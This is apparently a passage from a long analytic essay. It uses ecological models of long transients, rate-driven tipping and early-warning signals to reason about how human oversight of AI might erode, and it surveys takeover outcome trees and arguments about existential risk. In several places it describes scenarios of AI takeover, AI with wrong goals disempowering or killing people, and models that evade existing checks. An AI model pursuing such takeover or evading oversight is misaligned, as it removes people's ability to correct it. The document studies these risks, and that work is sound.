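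However, the example is weaker than it looks. The review's table lists the duration as one to five generations of the plants, which barely satisfies the turnover rule, while Morozov and colleagues describe this case and three others as lasting between five and fifty generations. A slow return to turbid water also doesn't show that a valley had recently vanished, since the lakes may have differed in how fast they responded.

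### Crawling past a saddle

A saddle is an equilibrium that attracts the system from some directions and repels it in others, like a mountain pass. A ball rolling down the ridge towards the pass slows as it gets there, lingers, and then rolls off to one side. Hastings and colleagues call this a *crawl-by*. It occurs when the system's history brings it close to a saddle and, unlike a ghost, needs no recent change in the landscape.

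Near the saddle, the deviation in the unstable direction grows exponentially. If it grows at a rate of 0.05 per year and starts at one thousandth of full size, it takes ln(1,000)/0.05, or about 138 years, to reach full size. After 92 years it is still only a tenth of full size. Halving the initial deviation adds 14 years to the wait, and halving the growth rate doubles it.

The best evidence for crawl-bys comes from laboratory flour beetles. Their numbers usually began to oscillate eventually, but in many cultures they first stayed almost constant for a long time. A model that describes the beetles' dynamics quite accurately has a saddle, and the initial numbers probably put those cultures close to it. Other cultures started with similar numbers but showed no such delay, and Morozov and colleagues attribute the difference to chance.

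A system can also pass several saddles in turn. In some communities, each of three species can displace one rival but loses to the other, as in rock, paper, scissors. Side-blotched lizards show this kind of cycle. In the standard model without noise, each period of dominance is longer than the last by a constant factor, but every one ends. A system can therefore have longer and longer periods of stability without ever settling, although noise would eventually stop the periods from lengthening.

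### Slow variables, chaos and distance

Long transients also arise when parts of a system change at very different speeds. In forests with budworm, for example, the insects can remain scarce for many generations while the trees slowly grow. If the speeds differ by a factor of 1,000, the calm phase lasts on the order of 1,000 times as long as the fast changes.

Judging such a system early can give exactly the wrong answer. Morozov and colleagues simulate two competing species, one of which grows 500 times as fast as the other. The fast species seems to be dying out for about the first 20 time units, but it eventually recovers and is the only survivor.

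Chaotic transients are harder to recognise because the system never looks still. In a model of a resource, a consumer and a predator, all three fluctuate irregularly for ever when the resource's carrying capacity is 0.99. At a capacity of 1, the fluctuations look the same for a long time, but then the predator dies out. This happens because a small range of population levels now leads to the predator's extinction, and the irregular fluctuations eventually reach it. Both reviews support this mechanism with population models but give no example from a wild population.

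Distance and delay can also lengthen a transient. An invading species that advances five kilometres a year needs 200 years to cross a region 1,000 kilometres wide, and an observer at the far end sees no change until it arrives. In some models of many linked sites, the length of the transient grows exponentially with the number of sites. In one model with a time delay, it grows in proportion to the delay. In a laboratory experiment, microbes went through a slow succession over six to twelve weeks, or 20 to 40 generations, but Hastings and colleagues say the mechanism is unknown because dozens of species were interacting on several timescales.

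### What noise does

A metastable regime ends when a chance event or an outside push carries the system over a ridge. A long transient has no ridge in the direction of escape, so it would end even without shocks. Ecologists do not always separate the two. For example, *Long-living transients in ecological models* (Morozov, Feudel and colleagues, 2024) uses "metastable regime" for the apparently settled phase of a long transient.

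The difference between a ghost and a true valley matters because noise affects them very differently. The table gives the mean time *x* takes to get from far below zero to far above it, for a ghost (*e* = 0.01) and a true valley (*e* = −0.01), when random knocks of strength *s* are added to the equation above.

| Noise *s* | Ghost | Valley |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 31 | 12 trillion |
| 0.02 | 31 | 26,000 |
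| 0.05 | 29 | 110 |
| 0.2 | 17 | 20 |

Halving the noise from 0.02 to 0.01 makes the valley last more than 400 million times as long but doesn't prolong the ghost. Shielding a society from shocks would greatly prolong a metastable regime, but it would not preserve an arrangement whose supporting feedback had already gone. When noise is strong, the distinction nearly disappears because the noise outweighs the effect of the landscape's shape.

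A settled metastable regime has the same expected remaining lifetime however old it is. But when noise is weak, a ghost has a nearly fixed total lifetime, so its expected remaining lifetime falls by about a year with each year that passes.

*Effects of stochasticity on the length and behaviour of ecological transients* (Hastings, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) explains that random knocks usually shorten crawl-bys, because on average they push the system away from the saddle. In the example above, a knock that raised the initial deviation from a thousandth to a hundredth would remove 46 of the 138 years. Knocks can also drive a system towards a saddle it would otherwise have missed, and repeated pushes in the right direction can keep it there.

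Noise can even sustain a pattern that would be brief without it. Dungeness crab populations at eight ports on the US west coast fluctuated widely for decades. Models fitted to the data suggest that the populations would have settled to a stable equilibrium if random disturbances had not kept pushing them away from it.

The 2021 paper acknowledges that chance complicates the definition of a transient. Any finite population will die out eventually, so in a sense every population is in a transient. The paper therefore sets aside cases in which extinction would take too long to matter ecologically, such as the logistic population that lasts trillions of lifetimes. That population has a real valley, so it counts as metastable.

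### Reading a short record

*Mapping the distinct origins of bimodality in a classic model* (Abbott and Dakos, 2020) cautions that people may assume a state is a stable equilibrium because it is common or long-lasting, but transients can also last and recur.

*Management implications of long transients in ecological systems* (Francis, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) shows how assuming a stable equilibrium can lead managers to a poor choice. The researchers simulated a native species and an invader that was still rare. The native-dominated state was a saddle, so the invader would eventually spread, but the early data looked like random variation around an equilibrium. When they fitted a model that assumed a stable equilibrium, four ways of managing the invasion seemed about equally good. A manager would then probably choose the easiest, which might be adding more of the native species. In the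 true system, that option controlled the invader much less well than the others and required intervention far more often.

Fitting a model with a saddle showed that adding natives was the worst choice, but did not always show how much worse it was. The standard statistical methods the team tried also gave a wrong picture of the landscape. The manager could not tell from the data alone that the model was wrong.

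Sometimes a longer record cannot answer the question either, because the regime ends first. In the bottom row of the table, the ghost and the valley differ at *x* = 0 only in their average drift, which is 0.01 per time unit for the ghost and −0.01 for the valley. The error in estimating that drift is *s*/√*T* after *T* time units of observation. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 400 time units, about twenty times as long as either regime lasts.

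Knowing the mechanism helps more than waiting. *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems* (2026) introduces algorithms that find ghosts in a model and trace the routes between them. These algorithms require a model. Morozov and colleagues discuss methods for reconstructing equations from short records, but describe the effort to tell transients from lasting behaviour as still in its infancy.

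### Managing a state that may not last

Francis and colleagues advise managers to test each plan against the possibility that they have misjudged whether the current state is stable. Managers should also decide whether they want to stay in that state or leave it, because the same transient can be an opportunity or an obstacle.

At Cedar Creek in Minnesota, researchers added nitrogen to grassland for several years, and two exotic grasses displaced a diverse mixture of native ones. The exotics still dominated decades after the additions stopped, even though soil nitrogen had returned to its old level. The exotic grassland may be a second stable state, in which case it will stay until someone intervenes, or a saddle, in which case the native plants will eventually return without help. Doing nothing is reasonable only in the second case, but mowing and removing the hay could help in both. Similar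 plots in England, mowed twice a year, recovered quickly.

The advice for a ghost is to change the outside conditions and the state of the system together. A lake may stay turbid for a long time after a phosphorus cut that was only just large enough to clear it. In the team's simulations, larger cuts shortened the wait, as the formula π/√*e* implies. Managers can also add alum to bind phosphorus already in the lake. In eight real lakes where phosphorus cuts worked, the response took five to 30 years, so someone who judged the policy after three years would have called it a failure.

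Staying in a desirable transient requires repeated intervention. At Lake Christina in Minnesota, removing fish that eat zooplankton kept the water clear for up to ten years at a time, but the lake always became turbid again. The necessary pushes can be small. With *e* = 0.0001, the system takes 157 time units to drift from −0.01 to 0.01. Pushing it back by 0.02 each time it reaches 0.01 would keep it in that range for as long as the pushes continued.

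The paper also recommends monitoring for longer and tracking more than the main variable, which in the invasion example means counting the native competitor as well as the invader. The authors call their work a small step towards advice practitioners could use directly, and much of the support for it comes from simulations.

### A calm period in AI development

Nobody has shown that political arrangements follow any of these equations, but the same problem of inference applies to them. Suppose that two rival powers deter each other, and that AI capability has already passed the level beyond which their balance cannot last indefinitely. Habit, slow procurement and uncertainty about the other side's weapons might still keep the peace for 30 years. Ten calm years would then be as certain as under a permanently stable balance, so observing them should not change anyone's view of whether the balance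 is temporary or permanent. They would only rule out transients shorter than ten years and make highly fragile regimes less likely.

Growing capability would also shorten the delay. If *e* rises from zero by 0.0001 per time unit, instead of stopping at 0.0001, the system escapes about 50 units after the valley vanishes rather than 314. An estimate of how long a balance will last based on today's capability may therefore be far too long if capability keeps rising.

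An unstable arrangement can still be useful because it can leave time for correction. With *e* fixed at 0.0001, bringing it back to −0.0001 restores a valley, and the system falls into it if it has not yet passed the new ridge at 0.01. The system takes 236 of the passage's 314 time units to reach that ridge, so this modest correction is enough for most of the passage. After that, a much larger correction, to −0.01, can still work until unit 304.

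A pause in AI training that would unravel after 20 years could thus be worth having if governments needed 10 years to develop reliable inspections, because it would only have to last until they could replace it with something better. But the pause would look most secure during the years when it was easiest to correct, so governments might see no reason to correct it.

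## How regimes end and what can be detected beforehand

The budworm's low-density regime can end when the forest grows until birds can no longer hold the insects down. It can also end when a chance influx of moths carries the population over the threshold, with no change in the forest. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues describe a third way in *Tipping points in open systems* (2011), in which conditions change too fast for the system to follow, even if the regime would be stable under every set of conditions along the way.

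In the landscape picture, the valley disappears when the system crosses a threshold. In a shock-driven exit, the valley remains, but a series of shocks pushes the ball over the ridge, after an average wait given by Kramers' formula. In a rate-driven exit, the valley keeps its shape but moves sideways too fast for the ball to stay in it.

In a simple climate model from the same paper, a warm climate can end in all three ways. The model balances the sunlight a planet absorbs against the heat it radiates, and a colder planet reflects more sunlight because it has more ice. If sunlight dims by 0.04 per cent a year, the stable warm climate eventually vanishes and the temperature plunges. If sunlight stays constant, large random disturbances from the weather can still end the warm climate. In the third case, the strength of the ice feedback shifts smoothly from one value to another, with no dimming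 or noise, and a stable warm climate exists throughout. The temperature recovers when the parameter that sets the speed of the shift is 0.18 a year, but not when it is 0.19.

Real exits can combine these causes. A threshold may be drawing nearer and making the valley shallower when a shock ends the regime early.

### When conditions outrun the system

The simplest example of a rate-driven exit in Ashwin and colleagues' paper is:

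d*x*/d*t* = (*x* + *L*)² − *m*

Here *x* is the state of the system, *L* is an outside condition that rises at a constant rate *v*, and *m* is a fixed positive number. If *L* stopped at any value, the system would have a stable equilibrium at *x* = −*L* − √*m* and a threshold at *x* = −*L* + √*m*. The distance between them is always 2√*m*, so no value of *L* is dangerous in itself.

As *L* rises, the equilibrium and the threshold both slide downwards, and the system has to follow. Let *y* = *x* + *L* be its position relative to the moving landscape. Then:

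d*y*/d*t* = *y*² − (*m* − *v*)

If *v* is below *m*, a system that starts at the equilibrium settles at *y* = −√(*m* − *v*), a constant distance behind the moving equilibrium. If *v* exceeds *m*, the right-hand side is always positive, so *y* keeps growing until the system crosses the threshold and leaves the regime. With *m* = 1, *L* can rise by a million at a speed of 0.9 without ending the regime, but at a speed of 1.1 the regime eventually ends.

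The total size of the change matters only if the change eventually stops. The table shows how far *L* can rise before the regime is beyond saving, for a system that starts at the equilibrium with *m* = 1.

| Speed *v* | Largest rise in *L* that the regime survives |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | any size |
| 1.01 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 2.1 |
| instantaneous | 2 |

A rise of less than 2 is safe at any speed, because it is smaller than the distance to the threshold.

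When *v* is only slightly above *m*, the equation for *y* is the ghost equation from the last section, with *e* = *v* − *m*. The system therefore lingers before it escapes, and a society could appear to be coping long after change had become too fast for it.

The critical speed depends on how strongly the system recovers and how much lag it can tolerate. In a linear approximation, a system with recovery rate *k* trails its equilibrium by *v*/*k*, so if it can tolerate a lag of up to *R*, the critical speed is *kR*. Institutions that respond twice as fast could then handle change twice as fast. But the approximation can be too optimistic. In the example above, the recovery rate at equilibrium and the distance to the threshold are both 2√*m*, so the approximation gives a critical speed of 4*m*. The true value is *m*, because the pull back towards equilibrium weakens as the system falls behind.

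A rate-driven exit can happen even when there is no second regime to enter. Ashwin and colleagues give an example with a single equilibrium that attracts the system from every starting point. If conditions change too fast, the system still moves far from that equilibrium and returns only after the change slows. They compare this to the "compost-bomb" instability, in which decomposition further heats peat soil that has warmed too quickly. Faster change can also be safer, since a system may pass through a dangerous range of conditions too quickly to tip, even though slower change would have tipped it.

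### Critical slowing down

Researchers look for signs of an approaching threshold in how quickly a system recovers from disturbances. Recovery slows as the threshold approaches, just as a ball rolls back more slowly when its valley becomes shallower. Ecologists call this *critical slowing down*. It should be detectable in ordinary fluctuations, so researchers don't need to disturb the system deliberately.

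Suppose that a small deviation from equilibrium shrinks at a rate *k* per year while random shocks of constant strength *s* disturb the system. A fraction e^(−*k*) of any deviation remains after one year. This fraction is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between one year's deviation and the next year's. If *k* falls from 1 to 0.1, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. The variance of the fluctuations, *s*²/(2*k*), rises tenfold because each shock fades less before the next ones arrive.

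Most of that increase comes late, because the recovery rate near a threshold where a valley and a ridge merge is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to it.

| Distance to the threshold still remaining | Recovery rate per year | Yearly autocorrelation | Variance compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 3.2 |
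| 1% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10 |

Halfway to the threshold, the change is hard to see. An observer would need over 400 yearly measurements from each period for the difference between 0.37 and 0.49 to be twice its standard error. Measuring more often would help, but even continuous observation would take about 160 years in each period. Detection depends mainly on the length of the record relative to the recovery time, which is one year at the start of this example.

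Variance also rises when the knocks get stronger, even if the valley has not changed. Doubling their strength quadruples the variance but leaves autocorrelation the same, so researchers usually look for a rise in both.

### Tests under controlled conditions

The signals do appear when researchers deliberately drive a system towards a threshold. In an experiment published in 2011, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a Wisconsin lake until its food web reorganised, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review of such work, reports that variance and autocorrelation in the water-quality and plankton data rose as the critical point approached. The signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

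Dai and colleagues found a similar result in laboratory yeast cultures. As they raised the daily dilution towards the level at which every culture collapsed, fluctuations in cell density became larger and lasted longer.

These experiments show that slowing down can be measured. But the researchers, unlike a forecaster, knew which way they were pushing the system and roughly what kind of collapse to expect.

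A collapse can also come without warning if the parts of a system are too similar. Krueger and colleagues describe a bundle of fibres under a growing load. When one fibre breaks, the others carry its share. If all the fibres are about equally strong, the first few failures can bring down the whole bundle with no earlier cascade. If their strengths vary widely, damage builds up gradually and there may be no single breaking point. Cascades clearly grow as the final failure approaches only when the variation in strength is intermediate. The equal-strength case would be the worrying one for institutions that all relied on the same AI system, because a history without small failures would not show that they were safe.

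### Shocks and the prosecutor's fallacy

A shock can push a system out of its valley without any slowing down beforehand, because the valley doesn't change. Ashwin and colleagues call such exits "intrinsically unpredictable". *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed that records of past collapses can still make these exits look predictable.

The prosecutor's fallacy is named after arguments like one in a 1968 Californian court case. The prosecution had argued that fewer than one person in 12 million would match a description that the defendant matched. But several people in a large city might match, so that figure was not the probability that the defendant was innocent. Similarly, finding a warning signal before most known collapses does not show that a collapse usually follows a warning signal.

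Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations that tended to recover above a critical size and die out below it. They held all conditions constant, so there was no approaching threshold to warn of, but 266 of 1,000 populations still collapsed by chance. Many of those populations showed stronger upward trends in variance and autocorrelation before they collapsed than did otherwise identical populations that survived.

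This happened because a population that crosses the threshold by chance, despite a pull in the other direction, usually does so through a quick run of bad luck. Successive measurements during that run are similar to one another and far from the average, which raises both indicators.

Boettiger and Hastings argue that the eventual collapse of these populations does not make the warnings correct, because each population was still more likely to recover than to collapse when the forecast was made. Their follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), adds that any unusually large excursion tends to show rising variance, whether or not it ends in a transition. Since a settled population goes through many large excursions for each one that ends in collapse, most such alarms would be false.

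In the 2012 simulations, fitting an explicit model of an approaching threshold avoided the problem, and none of the 266 collapsed populations gave a false alarm. However, this method requires the right kind of model, and Boettiger and Hastings do not claim it is immune to the bias. The more general remedy is to study systems that survived as well as those that collapsed.

The reliability of a warning also depends on how common real thresholds are. Suppose that 5 per cent of monitored regimes are close to a threshold, and that a signal appears in 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the others. Only about 17 per cent of the regimes that show the signal are then close to a threshold. Requiring a stronger signal before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms but miss more real cases. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends plotting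 this trade-off before relying on an indicator. It found that simple statistics such as variance could be unreliable even when the system behaved exactly as the theory assumes.

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) applies this reasoning to honey bee colonies. It examines whether a colony can plausibly undergo a regime shift, whether the shift would produce a signal, whether realistic measurements could detect that signal, and whether the signal separates colonies that later collapse from those that survive. It concludes that hive temperature does not give beekeepers a warning they can act on.

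### Lake records

The largest test on lakes used ordinary monitoring data instead of experiments. O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined plankton records from nine lakes, including Windermere in England and Lake Kinneret in Israel. They first checked which abrupt changes looked like threshold crossings, requiring a break in the record over time, a matching break in plankton plotted against environmental conditions, and two separate clusters of values. Of 18 plankton communities, two per lake, only four met all three criteria. In Lake Kinneret, for example, the microscopic plants met them but the animals that eat those plants did not.

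The team then compared warning indicators on 44 series that went through such a transition and 242 that did not. It chose the data processing that gave the best predictions for the transitioning lakes, which should have favoured the indicators. Most indicators still did no better than chance. Methods that combined several species did slightly better than those that used one, and a recent machine-learning method performed poorly.

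After the team cut the records off before each transition, they covered only nine to 30 years, with a median of 17. Failure on such short records shows that someone with typical monitoring data would have gained little from looking for slowing down, but not that slowing down was absent. The classification of the lakes was also uncertain, since it rested on observations alone.

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that ecologists should develop measures of lost resilience that do not depend on this type of threshold. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, are more optimistic about large parts of the climate system. They discuss North Atlantic surface temperature and salinity data from 1900 to 2020, in which rising variance and autocorrelation suggest that a major ocean current is losing stability. But they agree that the standard indicators assume small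 disturbances around a slowly changing equilibrium, an assumption that fails for exits caused by large shocks or rapid change. Two alternatives they discuss are skewness, which changes as extreme values become more common on one side, and flickering, in which a system switches briefly between two states before settling in the new one.

### What the measurements would be for AI

To apply these methods to AI, one first has to decide which regime might end. Suppose it is the present arrangement, in which people can still oversee and correct the AI systems they use. The variable *x* might be the share of consequential AI actions that someone can review and reverse. The recovery rate would be how quickly that share returns to normal after a setback, such as the release of a model that evades existing checks. The record would be a long series of measurements of that share, all made the same way.

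AI capability would be the outside condition *L* in this description, so looking for slowing down in benchmark scores would test the wrong variable. It would also produce false alarms, because any steady trend makes successive values resemble one another. Twenty points on a straight line have an autocorrelation of 0.85, even though no system is recovering from a disturbance. Researchers can subtract the trend first, but in a short series they cannot reliably tell a bend in the trend from a slow fluctuation around it.

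Even with the right variable, a single short series is not enough if conditions are changing fast. If oversight recovers from setbacks in about a month, detecting the halfway slowdown in the table above would take some 13 years of continuous data from each of two periods, or three years from each if it recovers in a week. Conditions would have to stay nearly constant within each period, and the setbacks remain about equally strong.

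The best public evidence on how fast conditions are changing is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

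Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR considered any rate of improvement from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one plausible. METR's main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

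Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The available series is also short, which makes it hard to interpret. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz observes that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump with no lasting change in the pace of progress, and that the unreleased models rule this out. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration in three of four measures, but several curves fitted each one well, so it could not give a precise growth rate.

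AI capabilities are also becoming harder to measure, according to a METR study by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR had earlier noted that models were approaching the maximum score on Anthropic's benchmarks. Scores near the maximum have little room to vary, so their variance can fall for reasons unrelated to stability.

METR's assessment is evidence about *v*, the speed at which conditions change. It does not locate a threshold, because METR measured neither *m*, the fastest change society could keep up with, nor how far behind society already is. If institutions could keep up with growth of up to 1.5 times the old rate, they would manage at 1.3 times and eventually fail at 1.9 or 3 times, all of which are within METR's range.

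Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that it applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra judged from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Within days the company announced that it had, based on what it expected from future models. The company set this threshold for its own decisions, and crossing it doesn't imply that any social regime has become unstable.

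The rate example suggests watching the lag instead. With *m* = 1, the system trails its equilibrium by 0.05 at a speed of 0.1, by 0.29 at 0.5 and by 0.68 at 0.9, so the lag grows proportionally faster than the speed as the speed nears its critical value. Ashwin and colleagues expect that warning methods could work for steady change of this kind. For AI, the lag might be the time between a new capability coming into use and a working safeguard against its misuse. If that delay grew proportionally faster than the pace of progress, it would be a reason either to slow development, as the proposals in the section on intermediate regimes would, or to make institutions respond faster. However, the delay takes time to settle at each speed, and progress may accelerate before it does.

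Researchers can also test recovery directly, as Dai and colleagues did when they added salt to their yeast. An AI company could disable one of its monitoring systems in a planned exercise and time how long staff took to notice and restore control. Repeating the exercise with each new generation of models would show whether recovery was slowing, at least for that kind of failure, without waiting years for natural fluctuations.

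## Whether superintelligence is one outcome or many

Measurements of AI progress cover what machines can do, but not who controls them, for what purpose, or whether any humans are still alive. The claim that humanity faces extinction or superintelligence mixes these questions by treating extinction, a condition of a population, as the alternative to superintelligence, a level of capability.

The two labels can both apply, for example if a superintelligent AI kills everyone and carries on with its own projects. They also don't cover every possibility, such as a world where people survive and never build superintelligence.

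Worlds that contain both people and superintelligence could differ enormously. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists several ways that very rapid AI progress could go wrong. Totalitarian states might concentrate power, people might gradually hand control to AI, or society might become immensely rich without people's lives getting better. The dominance and extinction doctrines that Amadori and colleagues describe start from the same capability but differ on who ends up in control.

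A world secure against extinction could also take more than one form. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that preventing the death of all humans requires someone to have the power to do so. One government could hold that power, or many could share it.

### From a capability to a regime

To describe a regime, one would have to specify not only that superintelligence exists but also who makes the important decisions, what they are trying to achieve, and what restores the arrangement after a disturbance. Equally capable machines could exist under different regimes. A single AI system might run the world's armies and factories and block every attempt to replace it, or several governments might each control superintelligent systems and punish any government that attacked another.

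Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, discuss a feedback that might hold such a regime in place. An AI with almost any open-ended goal has a reason to keep that goal, because changing it would make the goal harder to achieve. But they also accept Bostrom's principle that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so the same feedback could stabilise a different regime for each goal. They expect one AI to dominate eventually because software is easy to copy, but this would not determine which goal that AI has.

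### A tree with more than two ends

The two economists arrange the possibilities as a tree. They use "transformative AI" in a stricter sense than usual, for AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Such AI arrives within a given period with probability *p*₁. If it arrives, it takes over the main decisions with probability *p*₂. An AI that takes over has the wrong goals from the start with probability *p*₃. If its goals are right at first, it fails to correct them when circumstances change with probability *p*₄. The probability of "doom", meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment, is:

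*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If the AI takes over with good goals and keeps correcting them, the result is "cornucopia", explosive economic growth that serves human welfare. The table shows the results for every branch under three of the paper's sets of inputs. Growiec and Prettner chose these inputs themselves, rather than getting them from experts, to illustrate the range of expert opinion.

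| Paper's name for the scenario | No such AI | AI without takeover | Cornucopia | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 25% | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 0% | 70% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 0% | 20% | 64.8% | 15.2% |

The chance of doom is between 15 and 20 per cent in every row, but the chance of cornucopia varies tenfold. In the first two rows, outcomes other than doom and cornucopia have a combined probability of at least 70 per cent.

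Those middle outcomes might not last. The paper argues that slow human decisions would leave large gains unused and somebody would eventually hand control to AI to obtain them. If so, AI without takeover is a temporary stage. The argument assumes that nobody can enforce restraint for long.

Doom takes several forms, which differ in how long people survive. An AI that cares about nothing humans need could cause extinction immediately. An AI that values only some of what they need might keep everyone alive until it discovers how to produce what it values without the other things people need, such as breathable air. The chance of survival would then drop from one to zero at the discovery. An AI might also pursue something lethal alongside what people want. Or the risk of catastrophe might grow with the economy, while an AI with fixed goals does nothing about it. Finally, the AI might stop working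 and leave the people who depend on it to rebuild, and they might not survive.

The case of the missing necessity shows how hard it would be for people to classify the outcome they are living in. Until they discover that something necessary is missing, life might look exactly like cornucopia. But nothing maintains the good conditions, so they are a long transient rather than a metastable regime.

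Cornucopia also covers several outcomes. An AI that maximised total welfare might create a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. If it maximised average welfare, it might keep the population small, in the extreme case by killing people. An AI that maximised the welfare of the worst-off person would redistribute until everyone had the same. Cornucopia is permanent only because Growiec and Prettner assume that no other danger exists.

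A dictator with an obedient superintelligence is an important outcome, but the paper gives it no branch of its own. It would fall under "AI without takeover", which the paper treats as free of existential risk from AI. The paper acknowledges that its focus on takeover leaves out deliberate misuse.

### Two clusters of value

The two-outcome claim also has a moral version, about how good the future will be. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, by which people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues against it.

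They trace the rule to an assumption they call Dichotomy. Under this assumption, the value of possible futures falls into two clusters, one near zero and one at some high level, with little probability in between, and no action can move outcomes outside these clusters. The low cluster includes not only extinction but also a future in which AI took everything and kept some humans alive, much as people conserve giant pandas.

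Bostrom thought the concept of existential risk is most useful when plausible futures split fairly cleanly into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously.

MacAskill and Assadi separate two ways in which an action can improve the future. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if people avoid it, and count catastrophe as zero. If an action changes these from *P*₀ and *K*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₁, the gain in expected value is:

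(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The first term is the gain from lower risk, and the second is the gain from a better future given survival. In the main example, small terrorist groups will soon be able to kill everyone with bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarian control would permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5 per cent. With *K*₀ = 1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is −0.05. Someone following maxipok would choose the government, even though it lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95. The government would raise expected value only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5 per cent.

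The example also shows that two clusters are not enough to justify Maxipok. Both surviving futures lie in a narrow cluster between 0.95 and 1, yet the difference between them outweighs the reduction in risk. Maxipok also requires differences within the high cluster to be small compared with the changes in risk that people can achieve.

### Would good societies converge?

One argument for Dichotomy is that the best futures have a wide basin of attraction. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best course over time. A society that reached 1 per cent of the possible value might later reach 90 per cent.

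MacAskill and Assadi reply with the example of an immortal dictator who faces no rivals or evolutionary pressure. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might even avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

As people get richer, they could spend a larger share of their money on moral causes if their selfish wants are easier to satisfy than their moral ones. Suppose someone's utility is 100 ln *x* + *y*, where *x* is spending on themselves and *y* is spending on moral causes. They spend their first 100 units on themselves and the rest on moral causes. With 200 units, half goes to moral causes, and with a million units 99.99 per cent does. But some selfish wants never level off, such as the wish to live as long as possible. People might also spend the money on mistaken moral causes, such as building endless temples.

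Better advice might not produce agreement either. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares moral reflection to walking. People who start together and walk ten metres in any direction are still close, but after 100 miles they may be far apart. Most people today value health and wealth because these help with almost any goal. Superintelligent advisers would let people pursue their ultimate goals much further, and a life of pure bliss would then have little in common with a life of achievement. The essay puts the expected value of the future, given survival, at 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be.

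### Would a good future be easy to reach?

Another argument is that value has an upper limit, so most surviving civilisations come close to it. Suppose value is tanh(*W*), which rises with total wellbeing *W* but never exceeds 1. If a utopia confined to the solar system has *W* = 1, its value is already 0.76, and a civilisation a thousand times larger could add at most 0.24.

The limit on value has to be low enough that most futures approach it but high enough that the present world has not. If it applies to the whole universe, including any alien civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that value is again nearly proportional to that contribution.

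A hell ten times larger seems about ten times worse, so badness probably has no similar limit, and bad futures could have any value from slightly to enormously negative. Even if badness does have a limit, Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* shows that small flaws can matter greatly when good and bad things are valued separately and then added. For example, a civilisation might fill 10²² star systems with happy lives but devote one system to equally intense suffering. Using the function above, the good contributes 1 and the bad −0.76, so the total is 0.24, which is less than the value of the small utopia.

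Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the function avoids this result but creates another. A million galaxies of suffering, exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere, would have a total value of zero, and adding one solar-system utopia would raise the total to 0.76.

### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

The remaining argument for Dichotomy is that the best possible use of matter and energy produces vastly more value than nearly any other. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best use "valorium". A civilisation that produced it would be so valuable that any other would be worth almost nothing by comparison.

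Nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but that does not show that nearly all likely ones are. Car factories reliably produce working cars, even though almost no possible arrangement of metal is one.

The evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but sensations such as brightness grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus. The essay proposes a choice between ten years as good as one's best moments so far and three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral life. The three days would be worth more only if the best possible experience were over 1,200 times better than those moments. Most people would probably not choose the three days, but human imagination is a poor guide to what other minds could feel. MacAskill and Assadi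 remain agnostic.

### Divided resources and divided opinion

They also offer two objections that apply to any argument for Dichotomy. The stronger is that different groups may divide the resources of space among themselves. If only some of them produce valorium, the value of the future is roughly their share of those resources, which could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

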